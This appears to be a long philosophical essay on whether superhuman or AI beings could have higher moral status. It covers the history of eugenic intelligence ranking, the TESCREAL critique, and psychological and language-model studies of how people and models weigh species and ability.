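Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways a being might acquire higher moral status. It might have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality or the capacity for friendship and creative work. It might have a capacity we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might not count as a single individual. For example, it's unclear whether an AI system that splits into a hundred copies and merges again the next day deserves one vote or a hundred.

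He sees an obstacle to arguing that superhuman beings would have higher moral status because they have more of some quality. We don't think that people with intense joys and sorrows deserve more consideration than calm people, or that more rational or creative people do. If we are right about humans, simply having more of one of these qualities doesn't raise anyone's status. To have higher status, superhuman beings would need so much more of it that the difference became one of kind. Otherwise they'd be our equals in status, though their richer experiences might sometimes give them priority in practice.

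It is harder to rule out that a capacity unknown to us could raise moral status. Someone who thinks that only one thing grounds moral status, such as pleasure, can say that nothing else could raise it. But a pluralist, who thinks several capacities matter, has no obvious reason to believe that humans have all of them. Still, we couldn't use a capacity we can't describe to guide our decisions, because we wouldn't know which beings had it.

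Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, considers what to do when we can't tell whether an AI system is conscious. Suppose a fire threatens six robots in one room and five humans in another, and each robot has a 15% chance of being a person. If we treat the robots as full persons, we save them and let five humans die for what may be mere machines. If we treat them as property, we risk killing persons. We could instead give each robot 15% of a human's weight, so the six robots would count for 0.9 humans and we would save the five humans. But 34 robots would then outweigh the five humans, and if the robots really are persons, we would be giving each only 15% of the weight it deserves.

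Higher status would make this compromise much worse. If a system had a 1% chance of having status 1,000, its expected weight would be at least 10, and it would take priority over nine humans even though it was very probably not a superior being. A threshold view limits this problem because no being can count for more than 1. Schwitzgebel recommends that developers avoid the dilemma by not creating systems of doubtful personhood, but he expects the benefits of such systems to make this policy hard to keep.

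### Excellence without sentience

An AI system could also have superhuman abilities and feel nothing. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with formal proofs that software can check, and OpenAI cautioned that the results without them could contain errors. The model would be an example of such a system if most of the proofs are correct and it has no experiences.

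A perfectionist needs to know which of the proofs are correct, because an invalid proof isn't knowledge. Formal checking can show whether a given theorem's proof is correct, but not whether the model understands what it has proved. Bradford's theory values difficult work because it exercises the will, so applying it to a model also requires deciding whether the model has a will.

The proofs could be good in themselves without the model having moral status. People have good reason to protect a Vermeer because it is valuable, but nobody wrongs the painting by leaving it in a dark cupboard. Someone could likewise think the universe is better for containing the proofs and see nothing wrong with switching off the model. A theory of excellence gives a machine moral status only if we add that whatever produces or has excellence matters for its own sake, and most perfectionists don't need to add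 that.

Schwitzgebel distinguishes an AI system with vast conscious achievements of reasoning but no positive or negative emotions from one with no consciousness at all. Under some theories, the first system would rank above us, under others it would be our equal, and under still others it would not be a person. He assumes that the second would fall far short of personhood, though it might be worth preserving as an amazing machine. By this standard, the model in our example isn't a superior being, even if it proves many theorems.

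In *Agential value*, Nicolas Delon denies that moral status requires sentience, holding that all agents, as well as all sentient beings, have welfare and moral status. This could include a machine that pursued goals and felt nothing. But it is hard to explain how failure could be bad for such a machine. A chess program tries to win in some sense, but few people feel sorry for it when it loses. Delon needs an account of agency that excludes simple programs without relying on feelings.

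### Artificial persons

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) offers a more demanding account of what could give an insentient machine moral status. It uses Rawls's later work, *Political Liberalism*, in which a person is anyone with two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, or the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, or the ability to form, revise and pursue one's own view of what is worth doing. In questions of political justice, Rawls treated these powers as necessary and sufficient for full and equal membership of society.

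Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system with both would be a person, a being that can make valid claims on its own behalf, even if it felt nothing. They don't think current systems have these powers, and they think developers would probably have to build them in deliberately. The powers would also have to last. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient, but it's much less clear that it could be a person.

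The theory gives moral weight to certain kinds of reasoning, but roughly ordinary human competence in them would be enough, and greater intelligence would add nothing to a system's standing. A machine of average ability might qualify if it could reason about fairness and revise its own aims, while one that proved a thousand theorems but had no conception of its own good wouldn't.

People who base moral status on sentience will object that this misses what matters most, whether a system can suffer. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that feelings alone don't adequately explain what we owe one another, because people also want others to respect their choices and give them a fair hearing. They add that hardly anyone doubts that pigs are sentient, yet this has done little to protect them.

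The point about pigs shows that people often fail to act on their beliefs about sentience, but not that those beliefs are mistaken. The rest of the reply is stronger, but it supports the idea that other things matter besides feelings. A being might still have to be sentient to have any moral status, with the two powers giving it further claims. That would explain why we owe a person more than a pig and owe an insentient machine nothing.

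Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give a political reason for not adding a sentience requirement. Rawls wanted citizens who disagree deeply about religion and philosophy to share a conception of the person, so he kept contested theories of the mind out of it. Disputes over machine consciousness show no sign of ending, and a state that denied someone citizenship because of one side's theory would impose that theory on everyone else. A critic could answer that admitting insentient machines as citizens also imposes a contested view on people who believe that nothing can matter to a thing that cannot feel.

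They consider four responses to the possibility of artificial persons:

- add a sentience requirement to Rawls's conception;
- give up the conception;
- grant artificial persons the same rights on the same terms as humans;
- accept them as persons, but work out afresh what humans and machines would owe one another.

They tentatively favour the last of these. Natural and artificial persons would continue to exist in different ways and have different motives for cooperating, so identical rights might make little sense. An artificial person that could restore itself from a backup wouldn't need the same protection against deletion that a human needs against murder. Equal standing as persons therefore wouldn't by itself settle whom the lifeboat should save.

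Requiring the two moral powers for full membership of society raises the problem of severe cognitive disability in a new form. A woman who loves music, is frightened of strangers and will never have a conception of justice would lack a standing that an insentient machine might have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could reply that Rawls's conception covers only political justice, and that she has other moral claims on us. Those claims may protect her from cruelty, but they don't explain why she should be any less a member of her own society than a machine that would feel nothing if excluded.

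## The historical record of ranking people by intelligence

Governments have treated people worse for seeming to lack some mental ability. In the twentieth century, about thirty American states sterilised people, many of whom doctors had called feeble-minded. Nazi Germany sterilised far more, and then began killing disabled patients. Few philosophers who rank beings by their capacities want anything like this, but the programmes are evidence of how well officials measured ability, whom they ranked lowest and how they treated them.

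### Galton's grades of ability

The English scientist Francis Galton used mathematics to rank people. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he assumed that natural ability follows a bell curve and divided the curve into grades of equal width above and below the average. About one man in four belonged to the first grade above average, and only one in 79,000 to the seventh grade above it.

Galton had no test of ability, so he ranked men by reputation. Of the 286 English judges he studied, more than one in nine was the father, son or brother of another judge, and he took this as evidence that ability runs in families. We would also expect this if judges paid for their sons' education and introduced them to other lawyers. Galton knew of this objection but thought a truly able man would overcome almost any social obstacle.

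Galton also graded races, placing Africans about two grades below the English and the ancient Athenians about two grades above. Part of his evidence was that white travellers, who were hardly impartial, seldom reported meeting a black chief whom they felt to be the better man.

In 1865 Galton imagined a state examination that would pick out the most gifted young men and women, with £5,000 for each couple who married and a wedding in Westminster Abbey. He relied mainly on encouragement, but in 1873 he wrote that people he considered inferior who kept having children might one day count as "enemies to the State" with no claim to kindness. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock by breeding.

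### The first intelligence tests

Galton later measured people's reaction times, eyesight and grip, hoping to find signs of mental ability. In 1901 Clark Wissler compared similar measurements with students' marks at Columbia University and found almost no connection. The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had more success in 1905, using tasks of increasing difficulty to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. Binet thought such children could improve with training, and he objected to treating intelligence as a fixed quantity.

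Henry Goddard, who ran the research laboratory at a New Jersey institution for the feeble-minded, brought Binet's test to the United States and treated intelligence as largely fixed. He invented the word "moron" for adults with a mental age of eight to twelve. In 1917 he published results from about 150 immigrants whom his assistants had tested at Ellis Island. About four-fifths of the Jewish, Hungarian and Italian immigrants, and even more of the Russians, scored as feeble-minded. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and many of the immigrants had just crossed the Atlantic in steerage. Goddard found the figures hard to believe and suspected that poverty explained many of the low scores.

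During the First World War, psychologists tested about 1.7 million American soldiers. The white draftees scored an average mental age of about 13, so by Goddard's definition nearly half of them were "morons". The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out in 1922 that the average adult can't have less than average adult intelligence, so the standard had to be wrong. Some questions mainly tested familiarity with American life, such as one that asked whether Crisco was a patent medicine, disinfectant, toothpaste or food.

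The psychologist Carl Brigham used data from the army's intelligence tests in 1923 to rank European nationalities. Immigrants who had lived in the country longer scored better, which suggests that they had learned English and grown used to American tests. Brigham concluded instead that recent immigrants came from inferior stock. He withdrew his findings in 1930 and called the study "without foundation". By then Congress had passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Historians disagree about how much the tests influenced the act.

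Better tests can correct some of these mistakes, and modern ones predict school results fairly well. But the early mistakes usually favored the testers' own groups, and the testers were slow to look for other explanations of results they liked.

### Buck v. Bell and sterilisation in the United States

Indiana passed the first American law for compulsory eugenic sterilisation in 1907. Virginia passed one in 1924 and chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old at the State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded, as the test case. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She later said their nephew had raped her.

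The state argued that Buck, her mother and her daughter shared a hereditary defect. Binet tests put Buck's mental age at nine and her mother's at just under eight. The evidence about the daughter, Vivian, then about seven months old, included a social worker's impression that she didn't look quite normal. The eugenicist Harry Laughlin, who had never met the family, testified in writing that they belonged to the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class" of Southern whites.

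In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's compulsory sterilization law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in the majority opinion, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." He argued that since the nation may ask its best citizens to die in war, it may ask a smaller sacrifice of those "who already sap the strength of the State", and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes.

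Paul Lombardo's history of the case, *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (2008), shows how weak the evidence against Buck was. She had made normal progress at school until her foster parents took her out to do housework. Vivian made the honour roll before she died at eight. Buck's lawyer had served on the board of the Colony and called no witnesses in her defence, so the procedure that was supposed to catch errors of classification helped to make them permanent.

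Historians estimate that American states sterilised at least 60,000 people under eugenic laws, about a third of them in California. *Disproportionate Sterilization of Latinos Under California's Eugenic Sterilization Program* (Novak, Lira and colleagues, 2018) examined more than 17,000 recommendations for sterilisation from 1920 to 1945 and found that Latina patients faced a 59 per cent higher risk than other women in the same institutions. California did not repeal its law until 1979 and, according to an essay from the University of Fribourg, Oregon kept its own until 1983.

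### Sterilisation and killing in Germany

The German sterilisation law of July 1933 named nine conditions, beginning with congenital feeble-mindedness. Special courts of two doctors and a judge heard the cases, and the police could bring people to hospital by force. Doctors used a questionnaire that asked, among other things, for the capital of France and the discoverer of America. These questions tested schooling more than intelligence. Courts could still declare people who answered well feeble-minded for failing to prove themselves in work and family life. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that about 400,000 people underwent compulsory sterilisation.

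The killing began in 1939 with disabled children. An operation later known as T4, after its Berlin address, then sent questionnaires about adult patients to institutions across Germany. Medical assessors, who usually never saw the patients, marked on each form whether the patient should live or die. By T4's own count, it killed 70,273 people in six gassing centres between January 1940 and August 1941. Hitler halted the gassings after protests, including a sermon in which Bishop von Galen warned that the same reasoning would be applied to disabled soldiers and the old. Staff in many hospitals continued the killing by starvation and overdose. The museum estimates that about 250,000 people were killed in total.

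T4's forms covered a patient's diagnosis, time in care and ability to do useful work. Its organisers cared far more about cost, labour and racial purity than about knowledge or achievement. A low score on an intelligence test didn't by itself lead to murder, and many American states sterilised people for decades without killing them. But in both Germany and the United States, officials who judged someone a burden felt free to treat that person in ways they would never have treated their neighbours.

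### Rashdall's argument for the higher life

The officials who ran these programmes rarely said that excellence justified them. Hastings Rashdall (1858–1924), an Oxford philosopher and Anglican clergyman, came much closer to saying so. In *The Theory of Good and Evil* (1907), he wrote that the lower well-being, and perhaps the very existence, of countless Chinese and black people must be sacrificed so that "a higher life may be possible for a much smaller number of white men". He wrote that probably nobody would hesitate in this case.

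The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron opened his Gifford Lectures on human equality with Rashdall's theory. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the first lecture calls the theory "philosophical racism" and explains that Waldron examined it because it shows so clearly what a believer in equality has to deny. Mumford (2017), reviewing the book that followed, reports that Waldron criticized Rashdall for having no plan to educate the people he considered lower and for being willing to sacrifice most of the world's population for a minority.

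Rashdall held that the right act is the one that produces the most good. According to Skelton's *Ideal Utilitarianism*, he ranked virtue above intellectual activity, and intellectual activity above pleasure. He accepted that enough of a lower good can outweigh a smaller amount of a higher one, so the ranking isn't lexical. He also thought it self-evident that one person's good has the same value as the "like good" of anyone else.

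Rashdall wasn't an elitist about how to combine the value of different lives, because he held that the same knowledge is worth the same amount in anybody. But he counted only "like" goods equally, so if some people can enjoy only lower goods, he could give them less weight without saying that a Chinese scholar's understanding is worth less than an English scholar's.

To reach his conclusion about race, Rashdall needed at least two factual premises:

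- Most white people can live the higher life, and most Chinese and black people cannot.
- White people can improve their condition only by excluding the others from competition.

Both premises are false. China had been selecting officials by examination for more than a thousand years when Rashdall wrote, and one person's learning doesn't use up anyone else's. Many people shared his first premise. *Racial Progress*, a eugenics exhibition text reproduced by the Anti-Eugenics Project, describes races as "differing widely in physical, mental and moral qualities". The agreement of so many educated white people is weak evidence, since most of them had the same reason to want it to be true. Even if the groups had differed on average, Rashdall's division would have misclassified many individuals.

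His principle of value doesn't support the conclusion without arithmetic that he never did. If one higher life is worth a hundred lower ones, for example, sacrificing a billion lower lives would be worthwhile only if more than ten million higher lives depended on it. He needed a figure like this instead of "countless" because his ranking isn't lexical.

Rashdall's own theory also gave him reasons to reject the sacrifice. According to *Rashdall, Hastings* (Skelton, 2016), he shared the common-sense view that it is wrong to kill old, sick or insane people who burden the community, and explained this by the value of kindness and affection. He also thought it right to give up a little good for much greater equality. Anyone who refuses, out of kindness, to kill a sick neighbour needs to explain why kindness counts for so little when the victims live in China.

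Correcting Rashdall's facts removes his racism, but his rule, like others that simply add up the good, could still require sacrificing the humans who really can't do philosophy or mathematics for those who can. To rule this out in all cases, a perfectionist has to add a limit on what anyone may do to another person, such as Bostrom's principle that human beings are not disposable.

### Julian Huxley and the word "transhumanism"

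The biologist Julian Huxley is the most direct link between the eugenics movement and transhumanism. *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* traces his use of the word "transhumanism" from a 1951 article to his 1957 book *New Bottles for New Wine*. Huxley was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The Fribourg essay quotes his complaint at a 1962 symposium that modern civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that it was lowering the quality of human heredity.

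Huxley supported eugenics but opposed Nazi race science, which he attacked in *We Europeans*, a book he co-wrote in 1935. The next year he told the Eugenics Society that nobody could fairly compare the heredity of social classes while their living conditions were so unequal. He still thought society should raise the inherited quality of the population, and in the 1960s he recommended that couples use sperm from outstanding donors.

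Julian Huxley's 1957 essay on transhumanism is mostly about what people could become with better health, education and knowledge of themselves. He hoped that humanity would transcend itself "in its entirety", not just through an exceptional individual here and there. This hope, which Nietzsche would have found absurd, makes the essay more egalitarian than much of Huxley's eugenics, though he saw no conflict between them.

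It is less clear how much he influenced later transhumanists. The Fribourg essay calls him the movement's intellectual father, but More says he didn't take the word from him. A shared word isn't enough to show that the ideas have a common source.

### The TESCREAL argument

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make a much broader claim about inheritance. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements overlap in membership and aims, and together motivate much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task.

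In Gebru and Torres's account, Huxley and others moved eugenics towards a second wave, in which parents choose improvements for their children instead of the state deciding who may breed. Transhumanists extended the ambition from better humans to beings beyond humanity, and the other movements grew up around the same hopes. They say that, as a result, racism, ableism, sexism and contempt for the poor remain widespread among people building AGI. They conclude that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while companies talk of safety and benefiting humanity. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because researchers can develop safety protocols for these.

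Old ideas about race and heredity had a place in the early transhumanist movement, which gives the charge of continuity some support. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures" among them, though he thought genetic engineering would probably make these pressures irrelevant. In January 2023 he apologised for a message he had sent to an extropian mailing list in the 1990s, which contained a racial slur and the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people.

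They don't show how common those ideas are among AI researchers now, or that eugenics caused them. Racism and sexism are widespread in many professions whose members have never heard of transhumanism. To show that these attitudes came through the seven movements, one would need to compare the movements' followers with similar engineers outside them. Globaia stresses in its summary of the paper that the claim is about ideologies, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies. This makes the argument fairer to individuals but harder to test. The recommendation to prefer systems with defined tasks doesn't depend on this history, since such systems are easier to check.

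### Ancestry, choice and welfare

One reply to Gebru and Torres is that a view's origins don't make it false. Galton was a eugenicist, but people still use the statistical idea of correlation, which he developed. This reply works against anyone who rejects transhumanism merely because Huxley named it. It is weaker as a defense of a ranking whose only support is that it seems right. If earlier rankings seemed right mainly because they suited the people making them, that is a reason to check who benefits from the new one.

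Transhumanists also point to the difference between individual choice and state coercion. Virginia sterilised Carrie Buck against her interests, whereas Bostrom and More want people to be free to refuse enhancement. *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?* describes most transhumanists as supporters of a liberal and democratic order. Its example of acceptable enhancement is vaccination, which Holmes had used to defend compulsory sterilisation. When the chapter appeared, German law no longer required vaccination, but insurers paid for it.

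This difference matters more than any shared vocabulary, but the line between choice and pressure is often unclear. Californian institutions commonly asked families to agree to a patient's sterilisation, and the families knew that the patient might not come home without it. The chapter on transhumanism also concedes that people may one day need enhancements much as students now need computers. It mentions that some transhumanists, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, believe parents have a moral duty to select the embryo with the best prospects, a view it criticises as paternalistic. Even if no law enforced such a duty, parents of a disabled child might feel blamed for having her.

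Finally, many transhumanists are welfarists. They mainly argue, according to the same chapter, that people with greater abilities and longer, healthier lives will rate their own lives more highly. On this view intelligence is a means, and a less intelligent person's happiness counts as much as anyone's. Holbo (2019), in *Radically Transformative Virtue Ethics*, starts from Huxley's phrase "man remaining man, but transcending himself" and argues that transhumanism is instead a view about what sort of people there should be. That is closer to perfectionism, although someone who holds it needn't think that better people have stronger claims.

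Welfarism doesn't guarantee good treatment for the people at the bottom either. Defenders of sterilisation claimed to be protecting the public from poverty and crime, and Nazi propagandists presented the killing of patients as merciful and as a way to save money. They were wrong about the facts, and they either ignored the victims' welfare or made up claims about it. An honest welfarist would have counted the victims' welfare, but would have needed accurate information about it, and the institutions rarely asked them.

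For the same reason, the record is poor evidence against the value of excellence. The state did not sterilise Carrie Buck to advance anyone's intellectual work, and even if it had, that work could still be valuable. A perfectionist who wants every person to develop their abilities has a particular reason to object to Buck's treatment, because her foster parents cut short her education and the state then used her supposed ignorance against her.

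The historical record counts against giving anyone the power to decide whose interests matter less. A threshold defence of equality reduces the danger by giving nearly everyone equal status, but somebody still has to decide who meets the threshold, and Virginia's officials thought Carrie Buck fell below theirs. Accurate tests would have protected her and perhaps most of the other people called feeble-minded, but not the patients whose disabilities were as severe as the doctors said.

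## Experiments on how people and language models weigh ability

The patients whose disabilities were as severe as their doctors said needed other people to value them for something besides ability. Psychologists can test whether people value others this way by describing two individuals who need help and varying how capable each one is. Some researchers now put the same questions to language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of human writing.

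### Species and mental capacity

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six online studies with American adults on why people put humans before animals. In the first, 250 people read about humans and chimpanzees with lower or higher mental capacity. The researchers told them that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that every individual could suffer equally. The participants then imagined pairs of individuals with a fatal disease and only enough medicine for one, and said whom it would be right to save.

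More than three-quarters chose the human over the chimpanzee when the two were equally capable. When the chimpanzee was more capable, 66% still chose the human and 14% chose the chimpanzee.

Even the higher level in this study was below that of a typical human. A second study, with 253 people, therefore added chimpanzees with ordinary human abilities and others with abilities beyond any ordinary human's:

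| More capable individual | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

People gave ability some weight, but usually not enough to outweigh a difference of species. The bottom row averages three dilemmas, not all of which involve a superhuman being. In one, a chimpanzee with ordinary human abilities competes with a severely impaired human.

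Ability also affected choices between two humans. In the second study, 51% would save the more capable one, and 47% thought it equally right to save either. In the first study, where both humans were below the typical level, only 32% preferred the more capable one. People can have this preference without holding the hierarchical view. They may think that the more capable person has more to lose by dying, or will do more good for others.

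Some philosophers defend the equal status of severely disabled humans by pointing to the abilities typical of their species. Caviola and colleagues tested whether ordinary people think this way by inventing an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans. Some of the 559 participants read that typical Atlans were as clever as humans, and others read that they were about as clever as monkeys. The typical ability of the species made no significant difference to how much help an Atlan with limited abilities received. The philosophers' argument could still be right, but it doesn't seem to be why most people protect disabled humans.

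Loyalty to one's own species may explain more. In another study, 214 people said what a rescuer should do when all the beings involved had advanced, human-level minds. About 56% thought a human rescuer should save a human rather than an Atlan, while 40% thought an Atlan rescuer should save the Atlan. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a member of a third species, 72% said it should flip a coin. Few people, then, thought that members of every species had a duty to put humans first.

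Someone who puts humans first out of loyalty doesn't have to claim that humans have higher moral status than anyone else, so discovering cleverer beings wouldn't refute her. But she would have to accept that those beings could be loyal to one another and might leave her to drown for the same reason.

All these participants were Americans who answer surveys online for small payments, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The researchers also excluded some of the people who failed checks on whether they had understood the scenarios, such as those in the first study who kept rating the chimpanzees as less capable after reading that they weren't. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes people whose low opinion of animals may affect how they treat animals.

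### Children's choices

Children have had less time than adults to learn that humans come first, and they favor humans over animals less strongly. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 adults and children aged five to nine which of two sinking boats they would save, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs rather than one human.

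This experiment couldn't show whether the children cared less about species or less about intelligence. A later experiment that could separate the two appears in *Becoming Speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025). They tested 122 people in the United States and 185 in Spain, including children aged six to ten in both countries. They told a story about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others much less so, though all of them could feel pain and emotion equally. The participants then chose which of two boats to save, or said they couldn't decide.

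In the following averages, −1 means that everyone saved a clever person and +1 means that everyone saved the monkey:

| Monkey's ability | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the person's | −0.77 | 0.12 | −0.71 | −0.27 |
| Equal to the person's | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Above any person's | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

The middle row shows that children cared less than adults about species alone. The last row reports one of the few direct tests of how people treat a being with superhuman ability. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that about 47% of the American adults saved the person and 27% the monkey, with the rest undecided. About 64% of the American children saved the monkey.

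Spanish children clearly favoured the cleverer of two people, and both Spanish and American children were more willing than adults to let a person drown to save a superhuman monkey. These results are evidence against the idea that children are naturally egalitarian and learn prejudice from adults. The children may also have chosen the monkey because they found it delightful, like a cartoon character. The American children answered the question about the superhuman monkey last, after several others about clever monkeys, which could have affected their choice. But the Spanish children gave much the same answer when the questions came in random order.

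Adults in the Spanish study also chose between saving one very clever person and saving five less clever people. About two-thirds saved the five, judging again from the reported averages, and only about 15% saved the one. The same adults favoured the cleverer person when the choice was one against one, so they seem to have given ability a limited weight or used it to break ties. Those who saved the five were not applying lexical priority or maximax to this choice, but their answers would fit a hierarchical view with a modest multiplier.

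### Intelligence, feeling and moral concern

The rescue studies held the capacity to suffer constant, so they couldn't compare it with intelligence. Earlier psychologists had found that people think about minds along two dimensions, experience (the capacity for sensations and feelings) and agency (the capacity to plan and pursue goals). Theriault and Young (2014) write in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology* that this work linked agency to moral responsibility, and moral rights almost entirely to experience. People easily attribute goals to a chess computer, for instance, but wouldn't mind taking it apart when they grew bored with it.

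In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) challenged this division. They found in experiments that experience and agency independently influenced ordinary people's judgements about moral standing. They suggested that this explains why one philosophical tradition bases moral standing on pleasure and pain and another on rational agency, since each tradition builds on one of the two cues people use.

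The agency cue covers complexity of thought and way of life, so it is broader than intelligence. A species with high agency may also have families, customs and a history, and people who object to harming it may care about the destruction of a community rather than its members' intelligence. The explanation of the two traditions is also plausible but not established, since a philosopher could have started from the same intuitions as everyone else and still reached her view by argument.

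Experiments about AI systems let researchers separate the effects of more features. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), by Ali Ladak, Jamie Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis, reports a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers use to find which product features matter most to buyers. The 1,163 participants read descriptions of AI systems that varied in 11 features, including intelligence, autonomy and language, and judged how wrong it would be to harm each system. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

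All 11 features increased people's concern for the AI systems. The largest effects came from having a human-like body and from being sociable and kind, which included expressing emotion, recognising it in others, cooperating and making moral judgements. Intelligence also increased concern, but less than seeming friendly did.

The size of each effect depends on the descriptions used. Going from no body to a human-like one is a large step, while describing an AI as "highly intelligent" may add little to what readers already assume. The results also show that a designer could give an unfeeling machine a face and a sad voice to win sympathy for it. Almost no theory of moral status treats a face as important in itself, so concern prompted by a face is a poor guide to which machines deserve it.

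### Surveys on the experience machine

The rescue studies are about who matters. Surveys on the experience machine bear more directly on what makes a life good, since Nozick used the machine to argue that people care about more than how their lives feel.

In a study published in 2014, Dan Weijers asked students a version of Nozick's experience machine question, and 84% refused to plug in. Refusing also meant keeping the life they already had, and people often prefer what they are used to, which may explain some of the refusals.

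Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been put in an experience machine by mistake and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% wanted to stay. This rose to 87% if they were really in a maximum-security prison. Even if they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half wanted to stay.

If people refused Nozick's offer purely because they cared a great deal about contact with reality, far more of De Brigard's students should have left. Attachment to a familiar life seems to explain part of the original result. But about half the students were willing to give up a familiar and presumably tolerable life for a reality they knew nothing about, which suggests they cared about more than how their lives felt. De Brigard's groups were small, so a few students could have changed the percentages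 noticeably.

Weijers tried to remove familiarity from the choice. In his version, a stranger has already spent about half his life in a machine without knowing it, so neither future is the normal one for him. A small majority, 55%, thought he should choose the machine. But this version also has people choose for someone else, and they may be more willing to recommend a comfortable illusion to a stranger than to choose it for themselves.

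Some people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because the machinery puts them off. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that 29% of their participants said they would enter the machine, while 53% would take a pill that produced similar experiences. The tank and electrodes have no bearing on whether reality is valuable, so at least some refusals don't support Nozick's conclusion.

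Philosophers are more united. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran among academic philosophers, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine and 13% said they would. Unlike De Brigard's, the question didn't reverse the starting point. Philosophers have thought about the case longer than students have, but many first learned it from teachers who thought it refuted hedonism.

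Slightly more than half of the philosophers in the same survey favoured an objective list theory of welfare. This is some support for counting knowledge or achievement among the things that benefit people, but we can't infer from it how many of these philosophers are perfectionists.

### Personality and approval of mind uploading

Researchers have also used surveys to study who is attracted to the transhumanist idea of mind uploading. This hypothetical technology would copy a person's mind onto a computer, perhaps allowing her to live much longer or think much faster. In 2018, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues published four studies of it, with 952 participants in total. People who knew more science fiction tended to approve of a scientist who uploaded his mind, while people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn him.

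Laakasuo and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in a survey of about a thousand people, approval also correlated with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. A critic of transhumanism may be tempted to cite this as evidence that the movement attracts people who want power over others.

It would be a mistake to dismiss supporters of mind uploading because of a correlation in a large sample. Most of them may still be decent people, and approving of a story about uploading is far from believing that excellence has value in itself. Someone may want to upload her mind to see her grandchildren grow up. A defender of uploading could also use the same method to dismiss critics as people who are easily disgusted.

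A correlation also doesn't explain why people judge as they do. In the PhilPapers survey, 54% of the philosophers thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital copy would be a form of death, and 27% thought the person would survive. People in the first group have a good reason to condemn uploading that is unrelated to disgust or the value of intelligence.

People's traits matter more when they ask to be trusted than when they give arguments. A Machiavellian's character is relevant if he volunteers to decide which humans should be enhanced first, but we can examine his argument that knowledge is good in itself without knowing who made it.

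### How language models weigh species and ability

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven language models some of the tests that psychologists had used on humans. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. They asked each question 50 times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary.

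One test measured how far the models agreed with statements such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean more bias against animals. Americans in an earlier study averaged about 3.6, slightly more than the models.

The sinking-boat scenarios suggested the opposite. The models nearly always chose to save one human, even over 100 dogs or 100 pigs, and they preferred humans more strongly than either adults or children did.

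The researchers then used the six dilemmas from Caviola's first study of humans and chimpanzees. When the two individuals were equally capable, every model answered that saving either was equally right, whereas most people had chosen the human. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven models favoured it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick favoured neither. Nearly all the models also favoured the more capable of two humans, and more strongly than people had.

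Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models' choices may depend on cognitive ability and not on species as such. On this interpretation, the models save one human instead of 100 dogs because they rate human abilities as much greater. If so, they are closer to the hierarchical view than most people are. A model that chose on this basis might also put a superhuman machine before a human.

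But the models' other answers don't fit this interpretation well. In a separate test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating animals. The models refused or objected about 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin. When it was a pig, cow or chicken, they approved or raised no objection about 59% of the time. Pigs are clever animals, so it would be hard to use intelligence to justify treating them so differently from dogs, and the models' answers seem to reflect the habits of Western meat-eaters instead.

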